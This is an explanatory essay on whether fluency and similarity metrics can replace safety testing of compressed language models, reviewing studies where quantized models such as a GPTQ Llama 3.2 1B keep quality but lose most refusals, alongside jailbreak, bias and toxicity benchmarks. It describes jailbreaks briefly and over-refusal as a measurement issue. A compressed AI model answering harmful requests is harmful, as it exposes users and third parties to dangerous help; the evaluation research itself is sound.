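# Whether fluency and similarity metrics can stand in for safety tests of compressed language models

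## Compressed models, text metrics and safety measures

Llama 3.2 1B is a small language model from Meta with about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. People who run such models on laptops or cheap servers usually compress them first, then check that the compressed version still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured the writing quality and safety of a version of Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ to about 4 bits per parameter. Its BERTScore, which measures how closely generated text resembles a reference answer, was 8.49 points higher than the original model's. Its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declined, was 68.18 points lower.

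Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), from a research project that tabulates the same measurements, gives the raw values. BERTScore rose from 0.646 to 0.731 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals, counted by keyword, fell from 206 to 56 of 220 prompts (93.6% to 25.5%). When another language model labelled the responses, the refusal rate fell from 100.0% to 55.7%, a smaller but still very large drop.

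A team that looked only at BERTScore would have approved this model. According to Kadadekar, teams often do roughly that. They test text quality first and, if it has held up, they shorten, postpone or skip the safety tests. A *quality screen* is a rule that lets a compressed model skip safety testing because its quality held up. *Quality metrics* are the scores used in that screen, such as BERTScore. A *checkpoint* is one model in one compressed form, and its *baseline* is the uncompressed model it is compared with, or the least compressed version if no uncompressed one is available. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B is one of the 51 checkpoints, including baselines, in Kadadekar's audit.

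### Ways to compress a model

*Quantization* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A parameter normally takes 16 bits, in a number format with the abbreviation FP16, so Llama 3.2 1B needs about 2.4 gigabytes for its parameters alone. At 4 bits each it needs about 0.6. Four bits can only distinguish 16 values, so the quantizer works on small groups of parameters, commonly 128 at a time, and gives each group its own scale $s$. It replaces a weight $w$ by a small integer $q$, and the software multiplies back when the model runs:

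$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

Quantization with a scale of 0.02 stores a weight of 0.053 as the integer 3 and restores it as 0.06. An error of 0.007 is harmless in one weight, but the model has a billion such errors, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they affect all of its behaviours equally.

*Pruning* removes parameters by scoring each weight, for example by its size, and setting the lowest-scoring ones to zero. Some tools instead delete whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which speeds up the model more on ordinary hardware. *Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns to refuse only to the extent that its training examples include refusals, so distillation can lose safety behaviour for a different reason than rounding does. The opening case and the audit around it concern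 only quantization.

GGUF, one of several formats for quantized models, is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on consumer hardware. Its levels run from Q8_0 down through Q6_K, Q5_K_M, Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S to Q2_K. The digit is the nominal number of bits, K marks schemes that mix precisions, and a final S or M stands for a small or medium mix. Q4_K_M, for instance, keeps some attention weights at 6 bits and less critical weights at 4. Banterhearts reports an average of about 4.85 bits per weight for Q4_K_M and 3.44 for Q3_K_S.

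AWQ and GPTQ usually target 4 bits throughout, and both use a sample of text to decide how to round. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) runs the sample through the model and finds the weights that multiply large internal signals. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the signals down to match, so that the rounding error on the important weights is relatively smaller. GPTQ goes through the model layer by layer and looks for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that leave the layer's output nearly unchanged on the sample inputs $X$:

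$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \lVert W X - \hat{W} X \rVert^2$$

It rounds one column of weights at a time, each time adjusting the remaining columns to cancel part of the error. For the audit's checkpoints, the sample was 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) points out that neither method's sample included any safety-relevant prompts.

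AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints also run in different software from GGUF files. For Llama 3.2 1B, the audit ran the 16-bit baseline in the GGUF software and the GPTQ version in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The comparison therefore changes both the software and the weights, which Banterhearts lists as a confound that the study does not isolate.

Quantization can also apply to the *key-value cache*. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the software stores to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a long conversation, this cache can take more memory than the weights of a small model. Storing it in fewer bits saves memory without changing the weights. A one-line request adds little to the cache, so a safety test made of short requests does little to test this kind of compression.

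### Perplexity, ROUGE-L and BERTScore

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The reference here is the text itself, often WikiText-2 again. The model writes nothing during the test. According to Banterhearts, the papers that introduced AWQ and GPTQ typically report an increase of less than 0.5 at 4 bits.

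ROUGE-L compares a text that the model has written with a reference text. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the model's text gives precision $P$, dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall $R$, and the score combines them:

$$P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{\text{words in output}}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

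Suppose the reference is "the model should refuse this request" and the output is "the model should answer this request". Five of the six words match in order, so the score is 0.83, even though the one different word reverses the meaning.

BERTScore replaces exact word matches by similarity of meaning. A separate language model turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. The metric then takes the cosine similarity between each token of the reference, $x_i$, and each token of the output, $\hat{x}_j$, and keeps the best match for each:

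$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "I cannot help" and the output is "Sure I can help", with these invented similarities:

| Reference token | Sure | I | can | help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| cannot | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
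| help | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Recall is the average of the largest values in each row, (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.88. Precision is the average of the largest values in each column, (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.76. The combined score is 0.82. A real encoder might give "can" and "cannot" a lower similarity than this table does. The score would still be an average over tokens, so in a reply of two hundred words, the token that separates a refusal from an offer of help would have very little weight.

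The meaning of a BERTScore or ROUGE-L result depends on who wrote the reference. If the reference is the baseline model's own output, the score measures how far compression has moved the model. The baseline then scores 1 by definition, and a checkpoint can only match it or fall short. If the reference was written independently of the baseline, a checkpoint can beat its baseline. The opening case must use independent references, because the uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B scored only 0.646. The rise of 8.49 points therefore means that the compressed model's text moved closer to the reference answers, but it does not measure how close the text stayed to the original model's output.

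A BERTScore result depends on the prompts as well as the references. Kadadekar used 735 quality prompts for each checkpoint, of which 485 were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC, two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The rest asked for summaries, answers to questions, code, creative writing and classifications. The harmful requests were in a separate set, so the BERTScore figure does not cover the responses in which the model stopped refusing.

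The same data include two more text measures. Banterhearts computes the first, "coherence", as the cosine similarity between whole-sentence vectors, so it is closer to BERTScore than to a judgement of whether a text's parts fit together. The second measures repetition as the share of four-token sequences in the output that are distinct. For the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, coherence rose by 18.30 points, but the share of distinct sequences fell from 0.996 to 0.848, which might have made a reader suspect a problem.

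### Refusal, attacks, truthfulness and bias

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so it depends on which requests are used. AdvBench, which Kadadekar used, consists of direct instructions to do something harmful. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built a broader set of 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewrote each one in 20 other ways, including slang, misspellings, other languages and simple ciphers. They found that the rewriting alone changes how often models comply. Refusal rates from different sets are therefore hard to compare, but a checkpoint can still be compared with its baseline on the same prompts.

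The *attack success rate* is the share of responses in which an attempt to get past a model's refusals succeeds. Such attempts are called *jailbreaks*, and one example is a request inside a role-play story. A classifier usually decides whether a jailbreak has worked. If the prompts and labels are the same, the attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate. In practice, jailbreak tests often use tougher prompts, and the classifier often counts a response as a success only if it contains harmful content, so published figures for the two rates seldom add up to 100%.

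*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Without a test for it, a high refusal rate is ambiguous, since a model that declined everything would score 100%. Llama 3.2 3B, the next model up in size, shows the difficulty. In Banterhearts' table its refusal rate rose by 18.64 points at the Q3_K_S level while its BERTScore fell by 3.92. The model may have become more careful or merely less able to tell requests apart, and the audit's safety prompts include no harmless look-alikes that would settle it. (Kadadekar does use the term "over-refusal", but for any checkpoint whose quality drops by at least 5 points while its refusal rate rises by at least 5.)

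Two other tests often accompany refusal tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a popular falsehood, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles, and counts true answers. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests for social stereotypes. Many of its items describe two people from different groups and leave out the fact needed to answer the question. For example, an old man and a young man both arrive late, and the question is who forgot the time. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the old man. In the opening case, the score for resisting bias fell from 89.4% to 68.7%. Truthfulness fell from 55.0% to 50.0%, but that change could easily be noise, because the test used only 50 questions and Banterhearts gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The margin on the 220 refusal prompts is about 5 points.

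The two usual ways to label responses automatically are keyword matching and classification by a trained model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method is fast and easy to reproduce, but it ignores the rest of the response, so they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

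The alternative is a *judge model*, a language model that reads the request and the response and picks a label. Everything then depends on the definition in its instructions. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilling the request if it gives substantial content that directly helps with it, whatever apologies or warnings surround that content. Everything else is a refusal. Four invented responses to a harmful request show where this definition and a keyword list part ways:

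| Response | Keyword matching | Judge using Xie and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | refusal | refusal |
| "I'm sorry to hear that. To begin, you will need..." followed by working instructions | refusal | fulfilment |
| "Please don't do this. Someone could die." | compliance | refusal |
| "Sure, here is is the the..." followed by gibberish | compliance | refusal |

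The last row matters for work on compression because heavy compression can damage a model's ability to write at all. Under a keyword count, a model that produces only gibberish is scored as having lost its safety behaviour, while under the other definition it is scored as refusing every request. Both labels are valid, but a study has to state whether it reports how often the model still declines or how often it gives dangerous help.

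Judge models make mistakes too. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels to check them. They found that small models of about 7 billion parameters, after training on such labels, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as well as far larger models. Kadadekar reports both kinds of label for every checkpoint, with Google's Gemma 3 12B as the main judge.

### A correlate and a decision rule

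Suppose that quality and refusal tended to fall together across many checkpoints. That would be a correlation, and it would be worth knowing. It would not yet justify a quality screen, which is a decision about each checkpoint separately. Write $\Delta Q$ for a checkpoint's change in quality from its baseline and $\Delta S$ for its change in refusal rate, both in percentage points. A quality screen with tolerance $t$ approves the checkpoint without a safety test whenever $\Delta Q \geq -t$. If a fall of 10 points in refusal is the most that anyone will accept, the screen is safe only if

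$$P(\Delta S \leq -10 \mid \Delta Q \geq -t) \approx 0$$

In words, among the checkpoints that pass, almost none may have lost their refusals. A correlation coefficient does not give this probability. Six invented checkpoints show how far apart the two can be:

| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in quality | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −14 | −15 |
| Change in refusal rate | 0 | −2 | 0 | −20 | −50 | −60 |

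The correlation between the two rows is 0.95, but it comes almost entirely from E and F, the two broken models that any quality test would catch. A screen with a tolerance of 2 points correctly approves A, B and C, but it also approves D, which has lost 20 points on refusal.

Kadadekar calls a proxy rule "stronger than a correlation table" and says it must hold across model families and quantization methods, because a team will apply it to models that weren't used to develop it. It also must not lead the team to approve checkpoints that have become less safe while their quality looks fine. In these *hidden-danger checkpoints*, the refusal rate falls by at least 10 points while quality stays level or rises. Kadadekar's audit counts quality as level if BERTScore drops by no more than 2 points.

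A quality screen can be safe even if quality and refusal are only weakly correlated. If every checkpoint within 2 points of its baseline quality score kept its refusals, and refusal rose or fell at random beyond that, the correlation could be close to zero and the screen would still be safe. Correlation alone, whether weak or strong, therefore can't establish whether a screen is safe. A better measure is how many hidden-danger checkpoints, which stay close to baseline quality but lose refusals, pass the screen.

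A stricter tolerance would not have helped in the opening case. BERTScore rose by 8.49 points, so the checkpoint passes at a tolerance of 2 or 0, and even under a rule that requires an improvement. Treating large rises as a warning sign as well would stop this checkpoint but still let through the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 3B, whose BERTScore did not change while its refusal rate fell by 20.91 points.

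## The case for screening on retained quality

People use quality screens more often than they defend them in print. The strongest argument for them is that GPTQ and AWQ round a model's weights in a way meant to keep its internal outputs nearly unchanged, so a well-compressed model should behave like the original in every respect, including in what it refuses. On this view, when compression does go wrong, it damages the whole model, and an ordinary quality test detects the damage. Teams already run these tests, which take little compute, and repeating every safety test for every compressed file would mostly confirm what they already knew.

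Much of this is true. It gives a team good reason to discard checkpoints that score badly, but much less reason to skip safety tests on the others.

### What people measure after compressing a model

In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) tested their quantization method on OPT and BLOOM, two families of open models with up to 176 billion parameters. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and accuracy on a few standard tasks, such as predicting the last word of a passage. At 4 bits, the perplexity of the largest OPT model on WikiText-2 rose only from 8.34 to 8.37. They relied on perplexity because earlier work had found it particularly sensitive to quantization, which makes it a strict test. OPT and BLOOM also had no training in refusing harmful requests, so there was no trained refusal behavior for quantization to damage. In an ethics statement, they noted that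 they had used only the standard accuracy measures and called for a thorough study of secondary measures, bias in particular.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, also used perplexity, on the grounds that it reflects a model's performance stably. The perplexity of Llama 2 7B rose from 5.47 to 5.60 at 4 bits. They also tested a chat model, Vicuna, by asking GPT-4 to compare the compressed model's answers with the original's on 80 questions. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders because it tended to favour whichever answer came first. Other tests covered programming, arithmetic and image captions. Vicuna declines some requests, but none of these tests would have detected a change in how often it does so.

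Publishers of compressed models report similar figures. In April 2025, Unsloth, which offers quantized versions of open models for download, announced a new method with scores on MMLU and KL divergence (Daniel and Michael, 2025). KL divergence measures how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities lie from the original's. Publishers often express accuracy as recovery, the share of the original score that the compressed model keeps. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B that Google had trained with quantization in mind, Unsloth measured 67.07% on MMLU against 67.15% for the original, a recovery of 99.9%.

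Unsloth rejects perplexity as a measure of quantization error because gains and losses on different tokens can cancel out. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at two places in a text, and the compressed model gives it 0.25 at one and 1.0 at the other. Both models have a perplexity of 2, even though their probabilities differ at both places. Unsloth adds that many people calibrate and test compressed models on Wikipedia text, which makes the models look better than they are.

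By 2026 Unsloth had added coding benchmarks and two more measures of closeness. One, top-1 agreement, is the share of positions at which the compressed and original models rank the same token first. The other compares how the two models continue 300 prompts over 32 tokens. These are better tests than perplexity, but they measure general performance or closeness on ordinary tasks. The Unsloth page on the 2025 method has no refusal rate or other safety score. Unsloth may have run safety tests that aren't reported there, and other publishers may do things differently, but anyone choosing among Unsloth's Gemma files from those figures would be choosing on quality alone.

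Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, describes an even looser habit in which developers evaluate the full-precision model, assume the result also applies to the compressed one, and rarely recheck. The paper is an opinion piece, and neither Ferrara nor Kadadekar counts how many developers take such shortcuts.

### Small errors and total collapse

The argument from small errors starts with the goal that GPTQ and AWQ share, a layer output that barely changes on the sample text. For AWQ, Lin and colleagues compute the scaling factors from the average size of each incoming signal, $s_X$, raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and search for the $\alpha$ that changes the output least:

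$$s = s_X^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \; \lVert Q(W\,\mathrm{diag}(s))\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}X - WX \rVert$$

Here $Q$ rounds the weights, and $X$ again holds the sample inputs. For the version of OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, plain rounding to 3 bits raises perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raises it only to 11.39. Nothing in the formula is specific to refusals, so a defender of screening can fairly ask why refusals should suffer more than other behaviours if every layer's output stays nearly the same.

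One possible answer is that the search keeps the output stable on average over the sample text $X$, and text unlike the sample doesn't count toward that average. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the sample by compressing the same OPT model to 3 bits with either medical abstracts or company emails, then measuring perplexity on both. When the sample didn't match the test text, perplexity was 2.3 to 4.9 points higher than with a matching sample for GPTQ, but only 0.5 to 0.6 points higher for AWQ.

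The AWQ result gives limited support to screening on retained quality. Abstracts and emails are both ordinary prose, and a harmful request followed by a refusal probably differs more from the calibration sample than abstracts and emails differ from each other. Kadadekar measured a 61.82-point fall in the refusal rate for the AWQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, which was calibrated on text from Wikipedia.

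There is stronger evidence that these metrics can identify a model whose performance has collapsed. When Frantar and colleagues rounded the largest OPT model to 3 bits without any correction, any one of four tests would have been enough to reject it. Its perplexity rose from 8.34 to about 7,300 on WikiText-2, and from 12.01 to about 8,000 and from 10.13 to about 4,600 on the other two text collections. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 75.59% to zero.

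Unsloth's figures for Gemma 3 27B show a more gradual decline. (The names follow the GGUF pattern, with IQ marking another set of schemes for very low precision. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU.)

| Version | Size (GB) | KL divergence from original | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_XL | 15.64 | 0.024 | 71.47% |
| Q3_K_XL | 12.76 | 0.081 | 70.87% |
| Q2_K_XL | 9.95 | 0.221 | 68.70% |
| IQ2_XXS | 7.31 | 0.521 | 59.20% |
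| IQ1_M | 6.51 | 0.800 | 48.10% |
| IQ1_S | 6.06 | 0.973 | 41.87% |

The quantized models at the bottom of the table score badly on both KL divergence and MMLU, but the two measures agree much less near the top. Between Q4_K_XL and Q3_K_XL, the KL divergence more than triples while the MMLU score falls by only 0.6 points, so a team that watched only MMLU would hardly notice the change.

Even severe damage can look tolerable on some quality measures. Unsloth warns that its 1-bit versions tend to loop, return empty answers and fail to use software tools, although they can still answer short factual questions. Their top-1 agreement with the original model is about 77%, but agreement over 32 tokens is about 8%. A team that ran several quality tests would be unlikely to miss such damage.

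Even if general damage always lowered quality, a checkpoint with intact quality would only be sure to be free of general damage. The screen also depends on the premise that refusals fail only as part of a general breakdown. The collapse results can't support that premise, because nobody counted refusals in those tests. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B contradicts it, because it has a higher BERTScore and a much lower refusal rate.

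### Safety scores and general capability

A more ambitious defence would be that safety and capability mostly go together, so a test of capability is already a rough test of safety. The best evidence for this comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues studied which safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability. They were worried that a developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, then present the increase as progress in safety.

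Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. They gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most (the first principal component). This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare how the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

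| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 78.7%, 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 77.7%, 88.8% |
| Older tests with deliberately difficult or altered text (ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 81.5%, 65.5%, 45.8% |
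| Social bias (CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval) | 28.5%, 33.2% |
| Social bias when the question lacks the deciding fact (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (human-written, TAP, GCG) | −31.4%, −42.8%, −28.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks (WMDP) | −87.5%, −81.1%, −86.0% |

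Around half of the benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, so a defender of screening on retained quality could reasonably cite the upper rows. But no row measures refusal of direct harmful requests. The closest is resistance to jailbreaks, where all three coefficients are negative. With only 26 models, a coefficient of about −30% could be chance, so I wouldn't read these as proof that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. But they don't support the idea that more capable models refuse more reliably.

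The last row further weakens the case for the screen. More capable models contain more knowledge that would help an attacker, so a checkpoint that keeps its capability probably keeps that knowledge too. If it loses its refusals, it can do more harm than a checkpoint that has lost both its refusals and its capability.

Even the high correlations might not hold under compression. Ren and colleagues compared models that differ in size, training data and training compute, such as Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Mixtral 8x22B. TruthfulQA scores correlate at 83.1% with training compute, presumably because larger and longer-trained models store more facts and therefore repeat fewer falsehoods. Quantization instead adds rounding errors to a single trained model. A comparison of 26 different models doesn't show whether those errors damage knowledge and refusals equally.

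Ren and colleagues give an example of a score that means one thing within a model and another between models. The Brier score measures the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. Take a model that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a share $a$ of the time. In this simple case, the score has two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

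The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. A model with 90% confidence that is right 70% of the time scores 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If its developers correct the confidence to 70%, the score improves to 0.21 entirely because of better calibration. Another model that is right 90% of the time but has only 70% confidence scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which is better than the corrected model's score even though its calibration is worse. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 20.1%. A quality score could likewise track some kinds of safety across unrelated models and still be useless for comparing versions of one model.

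### Rejecting a checkpoint or waiving its safety tests

A team can use a quality screen to *reject* checkpoints whose quality has fallen, or to *waive* safety tests for checkpoints whose quality has held up. Rejecting requires no link between quality and safety, because nobody wants a model that loops or returns empty answers, whatever its refusal rate. If the team rejects a usable checkpoint by mistake, it can release a larger version instead and lose some disk space or speed. Kadadekar, who opposes substituting quality tests for safety tests, accepts that quality tests catch checkpoints where quality and safety collapse together.

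Waiving the safety test for checkpoints with good quality is justified only if almost none of them have lost their refusals. If a team waives the test for one that has, it releases that model to users and may not find out until somebody misuses it.

Saving work is also a reason to use quality scores to reject models rather than to waive their safety tests. Unsloth lists 14 compressed versions of Gemma 3 27B, and a publisher who drops the worst of them for poor quality doesn't have to test their safety. Waiving tests for the good ones would save more work, but perhaps less than it seems. Perplexity takes very little compute, but BERTScore requires the model to write answers, just as a refusal test does, and Kadadekar's audit used more than three times as many quality prompts as refusal prompts. A basic refusal test can therefore take less work than the quality test meant to replace it. Waiving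 does save work when the safety testing is fuller, with many kinds of jailbreak, several languages and human reviewers.

Kadadekar recommends running quality and safety tests in parallel. A team could instead run the quality tests first, discard the checkpoints that fail and run the full safety tests on the rest. It would release the same checkpoints with less work. The danger comes from shortening the safety tests for checkpoints that pass the quality tests.

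To justify waiving direct safety tests, a defender would need many checkpoints that kept their quality and were shown by direct tests to have kept their refusals too. Ferrara offers a little evidence of this kind. He tested compressed versions of several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, and found that they still refused harmful requests. His article gives no refusal rates or quality scores, so it can't show that a quality screen would have picked out the safe checkpoints. He also found stereotypes that the usual short safety tests had missed in about 24% to 27% of the models' open-ended answers. That share was similar across compression levels, so it is weak evidence that compression caused the stereotypes.

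## The case for testing safety directly

The opposing view is that no general quality score can replace a safety test. Safety covers several behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic language and not relying on stereotypes. Compression can weaken one of these while leaving another unchanged or even improving it, and a single score can't capture these differences. Research supporting this view has grown since 2024, but most of it covers bias, toxicity and jailbreaks, and little of it covers plain refusals.

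### The first broad tests

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tests three models with 13 billion parameters each, Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, after compression with GPTQ, AWQ and three pruning methods. It scores the compressed models from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and ethics, and uses MMLU to measure quality.

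At half the original size, quantization to 8 bits lowered no score by more than 3 points, but pruning half of the weights lowered at least three scores by more than 5. At 4 bits, which Hong and colleagues tested most closely on the chat version of Llama 2, no score fell by more than 5 points and some rose. The ethics score, which measures how well a model recognises immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. The 4-bit GPTQ model answered more of the questions and was harder to mislead with excuses added to the description of an act. The gain in fairness at 8 bits was not useful, because it came from the model declining to answer more than half of the questions, whichever group they concerned.

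Results at 3 bits were much worse. GPTQ lowered the toxicity score by about 50 points and the score on unfamiliar kinds of input by about 30. Although instructed to avoid toxic content, the 3-bit GPTQ model responded to 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for the less compressed versions. AWQ's largest loss was about 10 points, on fairness. Hong and colleagues suspect that 3-bit GPTQ damages the general ability to follow instructions, because the model also stopped answering in the requested format.

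They conclude that good MMLU scores can hide such risks, but their numbers support a weaker claim, that the size of a quality loss is a poor guide to the size of the safety loss. With GPTQ, MMLU fell by about 8 points while safety fell by 50. MMLU also fell by about 3 points with AWQ, so a screen with a tolerance of 2 points would have stopped both models.

In the same experiments, Hong and colleagues repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit compression three times, each time with a different random sample of calibration text. With GPTQ, some trust scores varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 at 3 bits, but this variation didn't show up in MMLU scores. Two publishers could therefore apply the same method to the same model and release files that differ in safety, so testing one file doesn't establish that the other is safe.

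### Less toxic, but no less biased

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested more checkpoints and examined each kind of harm separately. It used Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each of these four models was compressed with four pruning methods at eight settings each and with three quantization methods, which gave 144 models including the originals.

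They separated two kinds of harm. *Degeneration harm* is toxic or insulting text, which they measured by giving a model provocative prompts and scoring its continuations with a classifier. *Representational harm* is reliance on stereotypes when a model has to choose an answer. They measured it with BBQ and a similar test, UnQover.

Heavier pruning affected toxicity and stereotype bias differently. The continuations of Llama 2 13B became less toxic. With the simplest method, which removes the smallest weights, toxicity fell almost to zero because the model had stopped producing English and the classifiers labelled its gibberish as harmless. The stereotype tests only required the model to pick an answer, so gibberish couldn't lower its bias score in the same way. With the other three pruning methods, bias held steady or rose while accuracy fell sharply.

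Perplexity rose sharply in the models whose toxicity fell, so a team screening for quality would have rejected them. This result is therefore only weak evidence against the quality screen. But it does show that a safety score can improve because the model has got worse, so a direct safety test needs to be paired with a quality test. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting both.

In tests, quantization mostly preserved toxicity, overall bias and quality, but the overall bias score masked larger changes in specific kinds of bias. In an 8-bit version of Llama 2 13B, age bias rose by 9.4 points while bias concerning combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2. For AWQ, the changes were +10.6 and −1.5. An average safety score can therefore miss a loss that is offset by a gain, just as a quality score can.

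Quality metrics also disagree with one another. These are Xu and colleagues' figures for Tülu 2 7B, where MT-Bench is a 10-point rating of answers by GPT-4, and ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference:

| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | ROUGE-2 | Truthfulness | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.93 | 48.8 | 7.5 | 57.7 | 0.10% |
| 8-bit | 5.81 | 46.7 | 7.6 | 57.8 | 0.08% |
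| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.68 | 41.5 | 7.4 | 56.3 | 0.07% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 3.43 | 43.9 | 7.8 | 55.3 | 0.08% |

The AWQ version ranks first on ROUGE-2 and last on MT-Bench. Anyone who proposes a quality screen has to name the metric, because the choice decides which checkpoints pass.

Both 2024 studies used models from the Llama 2 period, and neither measured how often a model declines direct requests for harmful help. Hong and colleagues report a "refusal rate", but they counted any response outside the expected set of answers as a refusal, including a failure to understand the question. Xu and colleagues also left out compression of the key-value cache, which later work has examined.

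### Why the number of bits isn't enough

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, give reason to doubt that a publisher can test one 4-bit model and trust the rest to behave the same way. They compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models using four benchmarks, and their evaluations included human judgements. They built one of the benchmarks, a set of open-ended safety questions called OpenSafetyMini, because they considered earlier tests too simple to tell models apart.

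At 4 bits, no method was always the safest. At 2 bits, vector quantization gave the best results. It rounds small groups of weights together to the nearest entry in a shared list of patterns, instead of rounding each weight alone. A file label such as "4-bit" is therefore little help in judging a model's safety unless somebody has tested that compression method on that model.

Other work disagrees about how safe 4 bits is. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique it compared reduced safety, and that methods applied after training did worse than those that involve further training. It attributes the gap to the first group preserving less of a model's overall capacities. That explanation would support screening with quality metrics, since a quality test should detect an overall loss. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) covers six methods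 at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. It found that performance rose steadily with the total number of bits in a model, but reliability, meaning well-calibrated uncertainty and stable answers when the wording changes, peaked at 4 bits, so quality can't stand in for reliability.

### Pruning, distillation and quantization compared

Most of the later evidence covers quantization only. The main exception, *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), tests seven techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Four come from two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which set half of the weights to zero. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the size of the signal it multiplies, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. Each method is also tested in a stricter variant, 2:4, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights so that the hardware can skip them. The other three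 techniques are quantization methods: AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and internal signals in 8 bits.

The distilled models started as cut-down copies of the originals. Minitron-Depth keeps half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Minitron-Width makes the layers narrower, and Low-Rank Clone does something similar to Qwen.

The safety score averages three results, each as a share of the baseline's:

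$$S = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{J}{J_0} + \frac{X}{X_0} + \frac{M}{M_0}\right)$$

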